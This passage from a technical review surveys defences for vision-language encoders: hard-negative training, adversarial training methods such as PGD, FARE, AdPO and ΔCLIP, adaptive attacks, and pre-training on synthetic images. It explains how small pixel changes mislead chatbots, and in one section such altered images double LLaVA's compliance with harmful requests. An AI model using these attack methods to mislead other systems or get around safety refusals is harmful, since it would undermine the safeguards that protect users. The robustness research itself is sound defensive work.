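Most of the gain came from synthetic captions. Synthetic images alone added only half a point, perhaps because their artefacts distracted the model from the intended difference. The adaptive margin improved on the fixed one by 0.4 points, but it both drops suspected faulty pairs and gives more weight to hard ones, so it is unknown how much of that improvement came from filtering. Li and Li also found that training on half of the data gave 77.05%, nearly as much as training on all of it, so better pairs would probably help more than additional ones.

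Removing the synthetic positives lowered average accuracy from 75.58% to 72.79%, and accuracy on SugarCrepe++, which includes reworded captions that keep their meaning, from 66.44% to 57.99%. A model that sees only synthetic negatives can learn the shortcut of rejecting anything that looks rewritten or generated. Easy negatives, which are captions from other images, also helped. When the researchers applied the margin loss only to hard negatives, the model did better on the two tests that contain unnatural captions and worse on the two designed to avoid them, which suggests that it had learned the quirks of the synthetic text.

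The same remedy would suit ViSU. For each photograph, a trainer could generate a harmless synthetic version as well as an unsafe one, and use the preservation losses to keep the harmless version's embedding close to the photograph's. The encoder would then train on both safe and unsafe generated images that differ only in their harmful content. Hard examples are also used to train whole vision-language models, as in the Confuse-then-Contrast Fine-Tuning of the safety model Yuvion VL.

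## Adversarial training against altered images

Adversarial training computes new hard examples at every update, whereas in contrastive training the trainer usually prepares them once, before training begins. Each update involves searching for the small change to each image that most misleads the current model. The aim is for the model to give the altered image the same answer as the original.

Most of this work trains CLIP's vision encoder, because models that share an encoder also share its weaknesses. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues showed this with OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5, two chatbots from 2023 that combine CLIP's encoder with different language models. When they gave LLaVA photographs they had altered to mislead OpenFlamingo, LLaVA's CIDEr score for captions fell from about 115 on unaltered photographs to 25.5.

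### One training step

Adversarial training puts the attack and the defence into one objective:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is the right answer and $\delta_i$ is the change to the image. The condition under "max" means that no pixel value can change by more than the perturbation budget ε. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging change, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to withstand it.

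Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the loss on the image and its gradient with respect to the pixel values. The gradient's sign shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
2. Move every value by a small fixed amount in that direction.
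3. Return any value that has moved further than ε from the original to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat these three operations, usually two to ten times.
5. Compute the loss on the altered image and update the model's parameters to reduce it.

With a step size $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ for the projection, each inner step turns the current image $z$ into

$$\Pi\big(z + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_z L)\big).$$

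Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the budget is 4/255 and each step changes the value by 1. After four upward steps it reaches 104 and cannot go any higher. The later steps still matter because the best direction for one pixel can change as the others change.

An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. In adversarial training, each step of the attack adds another pair of passes, so a ten-step attack and the final update take eleven pairs, or roughly eleven times the compute. The true ratio is somewhat lower because the attack doesn't need gradients for the parameters.

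### Why tiny changes add up

A change that people hardly notice can have a large effect because an image contains so many values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528. Suppose a model computed a score by multiplying each value by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results. The most damaging change moves every value by the full budget in the direction that hurts, which shifts the score by

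$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{4}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.001 \approx 2.4$$

if the average weight has a size of 0.001. A typical pixel value contributes less than 0.00002 of this. If the score is the log-odds that a picture is unsafe, a shift of 2.4 can lower the probability from 77% to 23%. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.006, because most of them cancel out. Real encoders are not linear, but within such a small range they are close enough to linear for the gradient to give a useful direction.

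The linear model also shows why making a model more robust tends to reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose a pixel value differs from neutral by an average of $d_i$ in the direction that favours the right answer. Its weight adds an average of $|w_i|d_i$ to the score for that answer, but an attacker can subtract $|w_i|\varepsilon$. If $d_i$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the model does better under attack without that weight. Training with $\varepsilon = 4/255$ therefore teaches the model to ignore evidence fainter than about four brightness levels, even if it is reliable in unaltered images.

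This could make synthetic images harder to recognise, because the traces that image generators leave are often faint. Studies of robust encoders have focused on whether models understand a picture, so a developer who also wants to detect synthetic images should test detection before and after adversarial training.

### TeCoA, FARE, Sim-CLIP and AdPO

Four methods apply the min-max objective to a finished CLIP encoder. They differ mainly in what the loss compares.

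TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses labels as text. The encoder receives an altered ImageNet picture, and training raises its similarity to the name of the right class relative to the names of the other classes. With $s_k$ for the similarity to class $k$ and $y$ for the right class, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TeCoA. Its training uses only ImageNet's class names as text, so it can distort the vectors of everything else. It also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, while chatbots such as LLaVA use the vectors with their original lengths. A TeCoA encoder can therefore produce vectors that the rest of the chatbot was never trained to process.

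Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy $\phi_0$ of the original encoder and trains the new encoder $\phi$ to give the altered image $z$ the vector that the original gave the unaltered image $x$:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

The unaltered image is within the budget, so a low loss also means that its vector has hardly moved. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into a finished chatbot without retraining the projector or the language model. The researchers also prove that an image's similarity to any caption changes by at most twice the distance between its old and new vectors, divided by the length of the longer vector. This guarantee is loose, though. For vectors of length 10 that lie 0.5 apart, it allows a change of 0.1, but CLIP can switch to a wrong caption after a change of only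 0.06.

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced the squared distance with cosine similarity. Their method passes the unaltered and the altered image through the same encoder and trains it to make the two vectors, $R_c$ and $R_p$, point the same way. An encoder could satisfy this goal by giving every image the same vector. To prevent such a collapse, the loss has two halves, and each treats one of the vectors as a constant, an operation called stop-gradient (sg):

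$$L_{\text{Sim-CLIP}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(R_p, \text{sg}(R_c)) + \cos(R_c, \text{sg}(R_p))\big].$$

The stop-gradient probably does not prevent collapse. Both vectors come from the same parameters, so the gradients of the two halves add up to exactly half the gradient of the plain cosine loss, and that loss permits collapse. The encoder more likely stays useful because training is short and uses a low learning rate. Sim-CLIP also brings back the problem of vector length, because cosine similarity ignores it. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1, but FARE's loss for them would be 25.

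Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, brought a language model into the training and used preference optimisation. They attached CLIP's encoder to a small language model with 450 million parameters. For each image they computed an altered copy with FARE's attack and had the model describe both. The description of the unaltered image is the preferred answer $y_w$, and the description of the altered one is the rejected answer $y_l$. With $x$ for the unaltered image and question and $x'$ for the altered image and the same question, the first part of the loss is

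$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x')}\right).$$

This is the DPO loss, except that the two answers belong to different images. It discourages the wrong description of the altered image but does not teach the right one. A second part therefore trains the model to give the preferred answer for the altered image. It weights each token by the probability the model already assigns to it, so that training does not force the model towards improbable words. A token with a probability of 0.9 counts eighteen times as much as one with 0.05. When the researchers used ordinary supervised fine-tuning for this part, clean accuracy (on unaltered images) fell from 73.6% to 70.0% and robust accuracy (on adversarial examples) from 52.3% to 41.1%. After training, they moved the encoder into the larger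 LLaVA-1.5.

| Method | What training asks of the altered image | Data | Needed besides the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Its vector is closest to the right class name | ImageNet with labels | CLIP's text encoder |
| FARE | Its vector equals the original encoder's vector for the unaltered image | ImageNet without labels | Frozen copy of the encoder |
| Sim-CLIP | Its vector points the same way as the unaltered image's | ImageNet without labels | Nothing |
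| AdPO | The chatbot describes it as it describes the unaltered image | ImageNet without labels | Small language model |

All four use similar amounts of compute, since the main comparisons made two passes through ImageNet with ten inner steps. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that FARE takes about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. This is consistent with the image counts, because two passes through 1.28 million images are 0.02% of the 12.8 billion images that CLIP processed, and each image takes about eleven times as much compute. AdPO uses more compute per image because a language model has to write two descriptions and then take part in the update.

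### How the four compare under the same attack

*AdPO* has the fairest published comparison of all four. It uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, encoders trained with a budget of 2/255, and attacks of up to 100 steps on 500 images per test. COCO scores are CIDEr, and VQAv2 scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO, clean | VQAv2, clean | COCO, 2/255 | VQAv2, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
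|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 74.5 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 98.4 | 66.9 | 44.2 | 33.8 | 30.3 | 21.8 |
| FARE | 109.9 | 71.7 | 53.6 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 23.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 111.2 | 72.4 | 54.5 | 35.5 | 31.8 | 23.8 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 73.6 | 68.9 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 37.6 |

FARE and Sim-CLIP score too closely to rank, and both preserve clean performance better than TeCoA. AdPO's large lead in the table is less certain than it appears because AdPO may have faced a weaker attack. The rows for CLIP, TeCoA and FARE match those in *Robust CLIP* to the last digit, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them. *Robust CLIP* ended its attack with a more precise round and, for questions, added attacks aimed at particular wrong answers. *AdPO* describes neither step.

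Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, retested AdPO with a strong attack in several rounds. AdPO still beat FARE on clean and altered images, but both were weak. They also retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP for larger images, and this time FARE slightly outperformed Sim-CLIP.

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so these scores are mainly useful for ranking methods. Liu and colleagues trained the encoders of two models from 2025, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. On VQAv2, Qwen2.5-VL scored 84.3% before this training. After FARE, it scored 73.8% on clean images and 34.7% on altered ones. After AdPO, it scored 84.1% and 48.5%. The results for InternVL3.5 were similar. These models can therefore be trained with little loss of clean accuracy, but even after AdPO they answer more than half of the questions about altered images incorrectly.

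### The price of a larger budget

A trainer controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy mostly through the perturbation budget. Schlarmann and colleagues trained CLIP's encoder with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 and measured its average accuracy on 13 classification datasets it had not trained on.

| Encoder | Training budget | Clean (%) | Attacked at 2/255 (%) | Attacked at 4/255 (%) |
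|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

Doubling FARE's budget lowered average clean accuracy by 6 points and raised average accuracy under the stronger attack by 12 points. Results varied widely by subject. Training with the larger budget lowered clean accuracy on car models from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE and to 37.9% with TeCoA. On satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE. On ImageNet, the training dataset, TeCoA was at least as accurate as the original CLIP, so a developer who tests only on that dataset would miss these losses.

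Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what share of images is altered. If a share $q$ is altered at 4/255, the original CLIP classifies $73.1(1-q)$ percent of all images correctly, and FARE with the larger budget classifies $61.1(1-q) + 32.4q$ percent correctly. FARE classifies more images correctly only when $q$ exceeds 27%. Few services face attacks on that scale, but errors on altered images may do more harm than ordinary errors. If each one does a hundred times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.4%.

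### Adversarial training from the start

Fine-tuning on ImageNet adds robustness late and with a narrow range of pictures. Double Visual Defense, the method that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, uses adversarial training throughout CLIP pre-training and again during instruction tuning. The pre-training data was DataComp-1B, a web collection of image-caption pairs, with half of the captions written by a model. The researchers trained the text encoder on unaltered data first and then froze it. They trained the vision encoder, ΔCLIP, to match altered images to their captions, in three rounds:

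| Image size (pixels) | Images processed | Inner steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 224 × 224 | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
| 336 × 336 | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

Small images and few inner steps keep the compute manageable. The smallest images have 64 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the largest have 576. If compute is proportional to the number of patches and passes, the attacks made this schedule take about 3.5 times as much compute as it would have without them. The total is still about 260 times that of FARE, even before counting ΔCLIP's larger encoder. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

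ΔCLIP was also much more accurate under attack on ImageNet than FARE and TeCoA. At 4/255, its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE with the larger budget. In classifying car models under attack, ΔCLIP scored 88.0% and FARE 12.7%. ΔCLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet was 74.8%, compared with 76.6% for OpenAI's CLIP. By the calculation above, ΔCLIP would classify more ImageNet pictures correctly than the original CLIP once about 3% of them were under attack. It remained weak on satellite images, with an accuracy of 37.8% on clean images and 5.0% under attack.

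For the second defence, the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 during instruction tuning on images altered to push the model towards wrong words. They trained one version with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and another with 8/255. The 8/255 version took about a day and a half to train on 32 graphics processors.

| LLaVA-1.5 with | COCO, clean | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
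|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.7 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 94.0 | 25.0 | 61.8 | 31.3 | 22.4 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 106.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP and adversarial tuning at 4/255 | 116.6 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| ΔCLIP and adversarial tuning at 8/255 | 108.6 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Adversarial instruction tuning at 4/255 adds a few points with little downside, while tuning at 8/255 helps mainly against the strongest attack and noticeably lowers scores on unaltered images. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the model failed completely after adversarial instruction tuning.

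These results do not isolate the effect of starting adversarial training early, because ΔCLIP is also larger than the encoder used for FARE and TeCoA, takes larger images, and was trained on far more varied data. Its advantage in recognising car models probably comes partly from the web data, since an ordinary CLIP trained on another web collection also recognised 89.6% of clean car pictures.

### Large robust encoders since then

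Later work removed part of this doubt. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) proposed building chatbots around large encoders adversarially pre-trained on web data. Malik and colleagues extended the comparison in 2026. One of their encoders, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA. They also retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP at LLaVA's full image size of 336 pixels. The table gives average scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two captioning tests and four question-answering tests. The strong attack runs in several rounds and targets several correct answers.

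| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, simple attack at 8/255 | Captions, strong attack at 8/255 | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, strong attack at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
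| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

With encoders of equal size, adversarial pre-training still gave three times FARE's caption score under the strong attack and a better score on clean images. Size therefore does not explain the advantage, though the amount and variety of data might. AdvXL-G did worse than AdvXLCLIP-L on every measure, even though it is much larger and had an additional round of adversarial training on ImageNet. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that FARE and TeCoA lose performance because the encoder overfits to ImageNet when it trains on little else.

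Malik and colleagues also confirmed that adversarial instruction tuning fails with an ordinary encoder. Average caption scores fell from 100.3 to 54.8 on clean images and to zero under the strong attack. This is probably because the ordinary encoder's vectors for an altered image represent a different picture, and the language model cannot recover the lost information. Training the language model to give the right answer anyway may teach it to ignore the image.

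Even with a robust encoder, the best results came from not updating the encoder at this stage. Updating it along with the projector and language model lowered the caption score under the strong attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang and colleagues did update their encoder, but at a twentieth of the normal learning rate. A few inner steps were enough. The caption score was 42.1 with one step, 43.5 with three and 42.7 with five, so a trainer with little compute could use a single step, which takes about twice the compute of ordinary training.

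Developers can screen encoders for robustness before building a chatbot around them. Malik and colleagues trained a linear layer to convert each robust encoder's vectors into CLIP's, then measured how well the converted vectors could be used to classify altered images with CLIP's text labels. Encoders adversarially pre-trained on image-caption pairs did much better than those trained only to classify ImageNet images. They also later produced the most robust chatbots.

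### Changes that the budget does not cover

All these methods protect against images in which every pixel stays close to its original value. A sticker with a misleading word exceeds that limit because it changes a few hundred pixels completely. A symbol redrawn as part of a pattern, or a newly generated scene, has no original to compare it with. Min-max training includes none of these images, so it gives no reason to expect the model to handle them.

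Protection also fades as the changes grow. AdPO's encoder, trained at 2/255, scored 52.3% on VQAv2 at that budget, 22.5% at 8/255 and 14.9% at 16/255. Liu and colleagues found that attackers could still succeed within the budget when the false description was close to the true one, such as a white plate instead of a white frisbee.

As models become more robust, successful attacks begin to look like ordinary pictures. When Wang and colleagues attacked their most robust chatbots with pixel changes of up to 16/255, the altered images contained visible fragments of the text the attacker wanted the model to write. The researchers suggest adding images with misleading text to the training.

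Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested how robust encoders handle such natural difficulties. Their audit covered 22 models, including ordinary CLIP, six FARE and TeCoA encoders, and SigLIP 2, on classification, outlining objects and answering questions. It used three kinds of difficult image:

- Pictures with misleading words, including 1,000 photographs of objects that carry a wrong printed or handwritten label.
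- ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that an older classifier got wrong but about 90% of which people recognise.
- Generated animal pictures. A search program evolved the prompts until the pictures misled a classifier, which produced scenes such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day.

The robust CLIP models did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of these tests. They classified 34.2% of ImageNet-A and 31.6% of the labelled objects correctly. Ordinary CLIP classified only 38.3% of the generated animals correctly. SigLIP 2 did best overall without any adversarial training, which suggests that better and more varied pre-training data helps more with such images than adversarial training does. The generated animals are a less neutral test than the photographs because they disadvantage models that resemble the classifier used in the search.

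The figures from Wang and colleagues support the finding for ImageNet-A. OpenAI's CLIP classified 70.8% of it correctly, while FARE classified 40.6% after training with a budget of 2/255 and 23.7% with a budget of 4/255. ΔCLIP reached 46.1%, about the same as an ordinary CLIP trained on LAION-400M, so adversarial training from the start may avoid most of this damage. The audit did not include ΔCLIP, and it tested encoders with small add-on modules for each task, so complete chatbots might behave differently. These findings mean that developers of moderation models have to add disguised symbols and hidden text directly to the training data, as Yuvion VL's data does with semantic disguises.

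A robust encoder also does not make the model better at refusing harmful requests. Schlarmann and colleagues paired 40 harmful requests with images altered to make LLaVA-1.5 comply. With unaltered images, the model complied with 12 requests using CLIP's encoder and 13 using FARE's. With changes of up to 16/255, it complied with 24 and 15. FARE prevented most of the increase caused by the attack but did not reduce compliance when the images were unaltered.

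### Attacks adapted to the defence

A model's measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed. Testers therefore have to attack the defended model itself, with a method chosen to get around its particular defence.

It is easy to overstate a model's robustness by testing it on adversarial images made for another model. Schlarmann and colleagues altered COCO photographs at 4/255 to mislead LLaVA with its original encoder, then used them to test LLaVA with the FARE encoder trained at 2/255. It scored 115.5, about what would be expected on unaltered photographs. When they computed the changes against the FARE version itself, the score was 31.0.

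The strength of the attack matters just as much. In the comparison by Malik and colleagues, FARE's average caption score at 8/255 was 39.0 under the simple attack and 13.0 under the strong one. Hossain and Imteaj reported a COCO score of 86.4 for a FARE encoder, while *Robust CLIP* reports 31.0 for the same kind of encoder at the same attack budget. Sim-CLIP scored higher than FARE in Hossain and Imteaj's study, but its scores there are therefore no evidence of robustness beyond FARE's published results. Attacks that force the model to output an exact sentence need especially many steps. Schlarmann and colleagues ran theirs for 10,000 steps because the attack was much less successful with 500.

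Some defences block an attack by hiding the gradient it follows, but leave the model's weakness in place. One example is adding random noise to each image before the model processes it, which disrupts the precise pattern the attacker computed. Malik and colleagues found that noise raised LLaVA's scores under attack from nearly zero to about the level of robust encoders, with little loss on clean images. An attacker who knows about the noise can average the gradient over many noisy copies of an image and look for a change that works on most of them. The defence also held up against this adapted attack, but the researchers report that it does not protect against attackers who know the whole system and adapt fully to it.

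Warning a model in the prompt that images may have been altered worked less well. Earlier work had found that such warnings improved robustness, but it had tested only the simple attack. Under the strong attack, Malik and colleagues found that the warnings had almost no benefit for LLaVA with the ordinary encoder, though they did help when the encoder was already robust.

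## Pre-training on synthetic and risky data

Adversarial training produced the most robust encoders when it ran throughout pre-training. Synthetic and risky images may also help more early in pre-training, while the encoder is still learning which features to represent, than in a short fine-tuning run at the end. Fine-tuning can also change an unfrozen encoder, but a few thousand labelled images can hardly teach it a broad range of new subjects. Pre-training can teach it that range but requires much more compute.

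### Three options and their costs

A developer can pre-train an encoder from scratch on synthetic images alone, which gives full control over the subjects it learns. Hammoud, Itani and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP this way in *SynthCLIP* and tested it on ten kinds of object that never appear in the captions of CC12M, a collection of real web images. Their model classified 60.0% of the pictures correctly, compared with 44.2% for a CLIP trained on the same number of images from CC12M.

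Making one image took 0.9 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2020. The 30 million images in their largest dataset took about 7,500 processor-hours, or six and a half days on their 48 processors, which a well-equipped university can afford. Generating 5.85 billion images, the size of LAION-5B, at that speed would take about 1.5 million processor-hours, which is realistic only for large companies. Some newer generators need far fewer steps per image, so generation may be faster today.

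A developer can also add synthetic or risky images to a corpus of real ones. The added images can then influence every part of the model without replacing the real images. The developer pays extra only to make, collect and label the added images, but must already be running a full pre-training. At the scale of Qwen3-VL, only a few companies can do that.

Continued pre-training takes the least compute because it starts from a trained encoder. Keye-VL's developers adapted SigLIP to their own data this way. Hammoud and colleagues tested a short second stage of training, though they went from synthetic images to real ones rather than the reverse. After 40 passes through 30 million synthetic images, their model reached 30.5% on ImageNet. Five passes through 2 million real images raised this to 35.2%, above the 33.6% of a CLIP trained only on 8.8 million real images. The second stage added less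 than 1% to the number of images processed, so a small team could run it. However, narrow new data can displace what the encoder already knows, as it did when Yousaf and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ViSU's safe pairs alone.

### Replacing photographs, 2023 to 2024

The first large experiments tested whether synthetic images could replace real ones, and the early results looked very favourable. In *StableRep*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate ten images for each caption, then trained an encoder to give images from the same caption similar vectors. The loss works like the CLIP loss, except that it matches images to images and allows several right answers. Training minimises $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, where $q_i$ is the model's probability that image $i$ in the batch shares a given image's caption. The target $p_i$ is the same for every image that shares the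 caption and zero for the rest, and the targets add up to 1. Each batch held six images per caption, so every image had five matches, each with a target of 0.2. If the model gives each match a probability of 0.15, the loss is 1.90. The minimum is 1.61, when each match gets 0.2.

The table compares this method with CLIP and with SimCLR, an older contrastive method that trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image. All three used captions or images from CC12M. The scores are the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's vectors.

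| Method | Real images (%) | Synthetic images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 61.5 | 63.7 |
| CLIP | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| StableRep | – | 73.5 |

StableRep has no score for real images because a web caption usually comes with only one picture. Its lead comes at least partly from having several images per caption. It also used about 83 million images, while CLIP used about 10 million. A version that added captions to the loss outperformed CLIP with 20 million synthetic images against CLIP's 50 million real ones, but CLIP lacked the loss between images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

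CLIP itself did worse when trained on synthetic images than on real ones. Its accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures from the class names alone was 34.9%, compared with 40.2% after training on real images. Tian and colleagues suggest this is because the generator often failed to follow the caption. For instance, it drew hammerhead sharks with ordinary heads, so CLIP learned to match the word to the wrong image.

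Hammoud and colleagues replaced the captions as well. They used a language model to write many short captions for each of more than 500,000 concepts, selected captions so that rare concepts appeared often enough, and generated one image per selected caption with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet when images are classified using class names, the average accuracy of linear classifiers on nine other datasets, and an average score for finding the right image from a caption.

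| Training images | ImageNet | Linear classifiers | Image search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million real | 14.9 | 63.3 | 33.7 |
| 3 million synthetic | 9.5 | 63.7 | 33.9 |
| 8.8 million real | 33.6 | 76.7 | 58.9 |
| 10 million synthetic | 20.9 | 72.5 | 52.9 |
| 20 million synthetic | 28.0 | 74.6 | 59.0 |
| 30 million synthetic | 30.5 | 75.0 | 61.7 |

Models trained on synthetic images needed more than three times as many images to come close to the overall performance of those trained on real ones, and their ImageNet accuracy was still 3 points lower. With 8.8 million images each, the ImageNet gap was 15 points. Hammoud and colleagues also found that writing new captions for real images helped more than generating new images for real captions. Li and Li's later experiments with hard negatives suggested the same.

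The largest test is in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023), where Fan, Chen and colleagues trained CLIP on up to 371 million captions from LAION-400M. They paired the captions with the original images, images from Stable Diffusion, or both. When they used both, they picked one of the two images at random each time a caption came up. The table shows average accuracy on 15 classification datasets.

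| Captions | Synthetic (%) | Real (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9 | 9.9 | 16.5 |
| 16 million | 33.9 | 49.8 | 51.9 |
| 128 million | 42.9 | 62.3 | 63.4 |
| 371 million | 48.8 | 65.7 | 66.1 |

Training on 371 million synthetic images gave a slightly worse encoder than training on 16 million real ones, despite using more than 20 times as many images. Combining real and synthetic images helped a great deal when data was scarce but hardly at all at full scale. The study did not include a version with two real images per caption, so some of the gain on small datasets may have come simply from having two images for each caption.

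The gap varied a lot by subject. At full scale, the synthetic-only encoder classified 79.6% of pet breeds correctly, against 88.8% for the encoder trained on real images. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, the figures were 51.9% and 93.9%. Fan and colleagues looked for the cause in separate experiments with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Classes that the generator drew recognisably gained most from extra images, while variety within a class made little difference. Some classes hardly improved however many images the researchers added, because the generator could not draw them properly.

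Variety did matter across the dataset as a whole. Image generators have a guidance setting that controls how strictly they follow the prompt. Raising it makes objects easier to recognise but the pictures more alike. Fan and colleagues got the best CLIP results with a setting of 1.5, well below what people normally use to make attractive pictures.

### Several generators at once

All these encoders learned from a single generator, and they may have learned its quirks as well as the subjects of its pictures. Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *PolyGen* by using four generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2 produce varied pictures that follow the prompt loosely, while SDXL-Turbo and SANA follow it closely but produce pictures that look more alike. The reasoning is that when all four generate pictures from the same caption, the pictures reliably share only the subject,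 so the encoder should learn the subject.

In every version, the researchers trained CLIP from scratch on 500,000 synthetic images, so using four images per caption left only 125,000 different captions. ImageNet scores count an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's top five guesses.

| Images per caption | Generators | ImageNet | Linear classifiers | Image search | Overall change |
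|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.15 | 49.1 | 11.6 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 8.92 | 48.9 | 12.8 | +6.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 9.56 | 49.8 | 14.8 | +14.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 9.86 | 48.9 | 16.1 | +19.0% |

The first row reproduces the SynthCLIP recipe at this small scale. The overall change is the average of the relative changes on five kinds of task, so a rise in image search from 11.6 to 16.1 counts as 39%. Most of the 19% gain comes from using several images per caption, as in StableRep. Using four generators instead of one added about 5 percentage points to it.

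Brusini and colleagues say their method narrows the gap to real data, but they trained no model on real images, so how much of the gap remains is unknown. The most recent large-scale measurement is the 17-point gap that Fan and colleagues found in 2023 with 371 million captions. Using several generators also cannot correct a fault they all share. Brusini and colleagues compared their four generators with real photographs and found that all of them weakened fine detail, SDXL-Turbo most of all.

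Generators that make better-looking images do not necessarily make better training data. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports that newer models tend to place one clear object in the middle of a blurred or plain background. Several of them were useful for training only when the prompts were varied and detailed. A developer generating a corpus should therefore work on the prompts and train a small model on a sample before paying for millions of images.

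### Effects on synthetic images

StableRep, SynthCLIP, the scaling study and PolyGen tested their encoders almost entirely on real images. Their results show how well synthetic images can replace photographs in training, which matters when photographs are scarce or legally difficult to use. They leave open whether an encoder trained on synthetic images understands such images better or recognises them more often.

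PolyGen could even make generated images harder for an encoder to recognize. In one version, Brusini and colleagues added a loss that pulls together the vectors of the four images generated from the same caption. ImageNet accuracy rose from 9.86% to 11.34%, but the accuracy of linear classifiers fell from 48.9% to 42.9%. The researchers think the encoder stopped capturing textures and other low-level cues. If so, it may also have lost the traces that distinguish a generated image from a photograph. The study did not test this by training a linear classifier to detect synthetic images.

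The best evidence that pre-training on synthetic images helps encoders recognize them comes from encoders whose training data included such images by accident. Zhou and colleagues compared older and newer encoders with the same linear-classifier test they had used on SigLIP. On pictures from social media and forums, accuracy rose from 65.4% with MetaCLIP to 84.2% with MetaCLIP 2, and from 63.6% with DINOv2 to 94.0% with DINOv3. The DINO encoders train on images without captions, but some other encoders seem to have learned the concept of AI generation directly from captions. When the researchers compared synthetic images with a list of words, MetaCLIP 2 placed most collections closest to "AI generated", presumably because people who post such images often label them.

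They also compared two versions of DINOv3, one trained on web images and the other on satellite images, which contain no synthetic pictures. In one collection, the web version detected 89.5% of the synthetic images and the satellite version 12.1%. Zhou and colleagues treat this as strong support for their explanation. But the satellite images also contained no faces, rooms or street scenes, so the two training sets differed in much more than synthetic content.

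Exposure to generated images explains SigLIP 2's performance less well. According to Zhou and colleagues, its training data dates from 2022, before generated images became widespread on the web, and the model does not associate them with the words "AI generated". Yet it scored 21 points higher than the first SigLIP on the same pictures. Something else, such as its additional training objectives, must account for at least part of the improvement.

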